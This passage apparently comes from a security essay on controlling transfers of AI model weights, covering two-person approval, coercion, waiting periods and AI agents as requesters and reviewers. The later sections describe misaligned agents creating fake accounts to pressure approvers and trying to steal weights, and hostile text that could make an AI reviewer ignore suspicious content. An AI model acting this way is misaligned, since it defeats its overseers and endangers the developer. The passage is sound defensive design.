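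The developer loses much of its control once another organization holds the weights. A receipt shows that they arrived, but not how many copies the recipient made later. This is a reason to ask whether the recipient needs the weights at all. An outside evaluator can run many tests by sending questions to a model that stays in the enclave. If a test involves examining the weights directly, the evaluator could send approved code into the enclave or work at the developer's site.

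Approvers will be under the most pressure when a cloud partner needs the weights for a public release. If the request arrives an hour before the launch, a refusal could embarrass the company and anger senior managers. Even a conscientious approver may approve the transfer before the paperwork is complete.

The developer can avoid most of this pressure by sending encrypted weights several days early and keeping the key. On release day, once the slower checks were done, two people would only have to approve sending the key to the partner's registered hardware. They would still have to treat the key as carefully as the weights, because it gives access to all of them.

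Sometimes engineers will find a fault at the last minute and need to send a corrected model. The company should decide in advance who can postpone a launch, and that person's bonus should not depend on the launch date.

### Coercion by a government

A second approver gives much less protection against a government that can threaten several employees at once. Nevo lists bribery, extortion and planting job candidates among the ways to get help from inside a company. He suggests that key employees who could undermine security on their own may need special protection. A two-person rule should leave fewer such employees, but the approvers may need protection too.

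Random selection makes coercion less reliable. If attackers had coerced two of six custodians before a request arrived, the system would have a one-in-three chance of choosing one of them. The attackers would have to coerce all six to be certain, and each additional person they approached might report them.

A waiting period would also help. If every bulk transfer had to wait 24 hours after approval, and several people at each site could cancel it, attackers would have to control the approver for a whole day without anyone else becoming suspicious. Approvers could also have a duress code that appears to approve the transfer but stops it and alerts the security team. An emergency override should not shorten the wait, because almost no emergency requires a company to send its weights somewhere within the hour.

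These measures work best against secret threats. They cannot stop a government that openly orders the company to hand over its weights or sends soldiers to seize the building.

### AI agents as requesters and reviewers

AI agents will also ask to move data. Thiergart and colleagues expect AI models to write and run research experiments, and their draft places those experiments outside weight enclaves, in confined environments with few privileges. The agents will still need results from inside the enclaves and may sometimes ask for a checkpoint.

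Agents could easily overwhelm human approvers. If 1,000 agents each made two requests a day and each request took five minutes to review, the reviews would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 full-time approvers. Routine requests from agents should therefore go through approved channels with strict size limits. For a bulk transfer, a named employee should examine the agent's request and submit it as their own. That employee then becomes the requester, so someone else has to approve the transfer.

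Agents may also try to influence the people who review their work. For example, an agent whose request was refused might create fake accounts to make it seem that several employees want the transfer. An approval system should prevent agents from contacting approvers privately and accept approvals only from verified people's accounts. Approvers should see a short request in a fixed format, along with facts the system gathered independently, instead of a long argument from the agent.

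The SL5 draft treats AI models that are misaligned or under an attacker's control as a distinct kind of insider threat. It does not yet include measures specifically for them, though many of its defenses against foreign governments would help. For example, an agent trying to steal weights would face the bandwidth limit and could not carry a drive out of the building.

AI systems may be more useful as reviewers than as requesters. They can read every log entry, compare a request with thousands of earlier ones, and detect that an engineer has asked six times to raise the same limit. But Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers can write inputs designed to compromise an AI code reviewer, and they consider reliably detecting such inputs an unsolved research problem. A file awaiting release could similarly contain text that causes an AI reviewer to ignore everything suspicious in the file.

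Adding another copy of the same model would help little, because text that misled one copy would probably mislead the other. Letting copies of one model both request and approve a transfer would be especially unwise. Two different models might share fewer mistakes, but developers often train models on similar data, so their judgments may still be far from independent.

It is safer to let an AI reviewer delay a transfer but not approve one. If the reviewer wrongly stops a transfer, the developer loses some time, but a person can correct the mistake. With 2,000 requests a day, wrongly stopping 1% of them would leave people with 20 extra cases to examine each day. With 17 decisions a month on bulk transfers, the same error rate would produce about one false alarm every six months, so a developer could reasonably have an AI system check every bulk transfer in addition to the two people.
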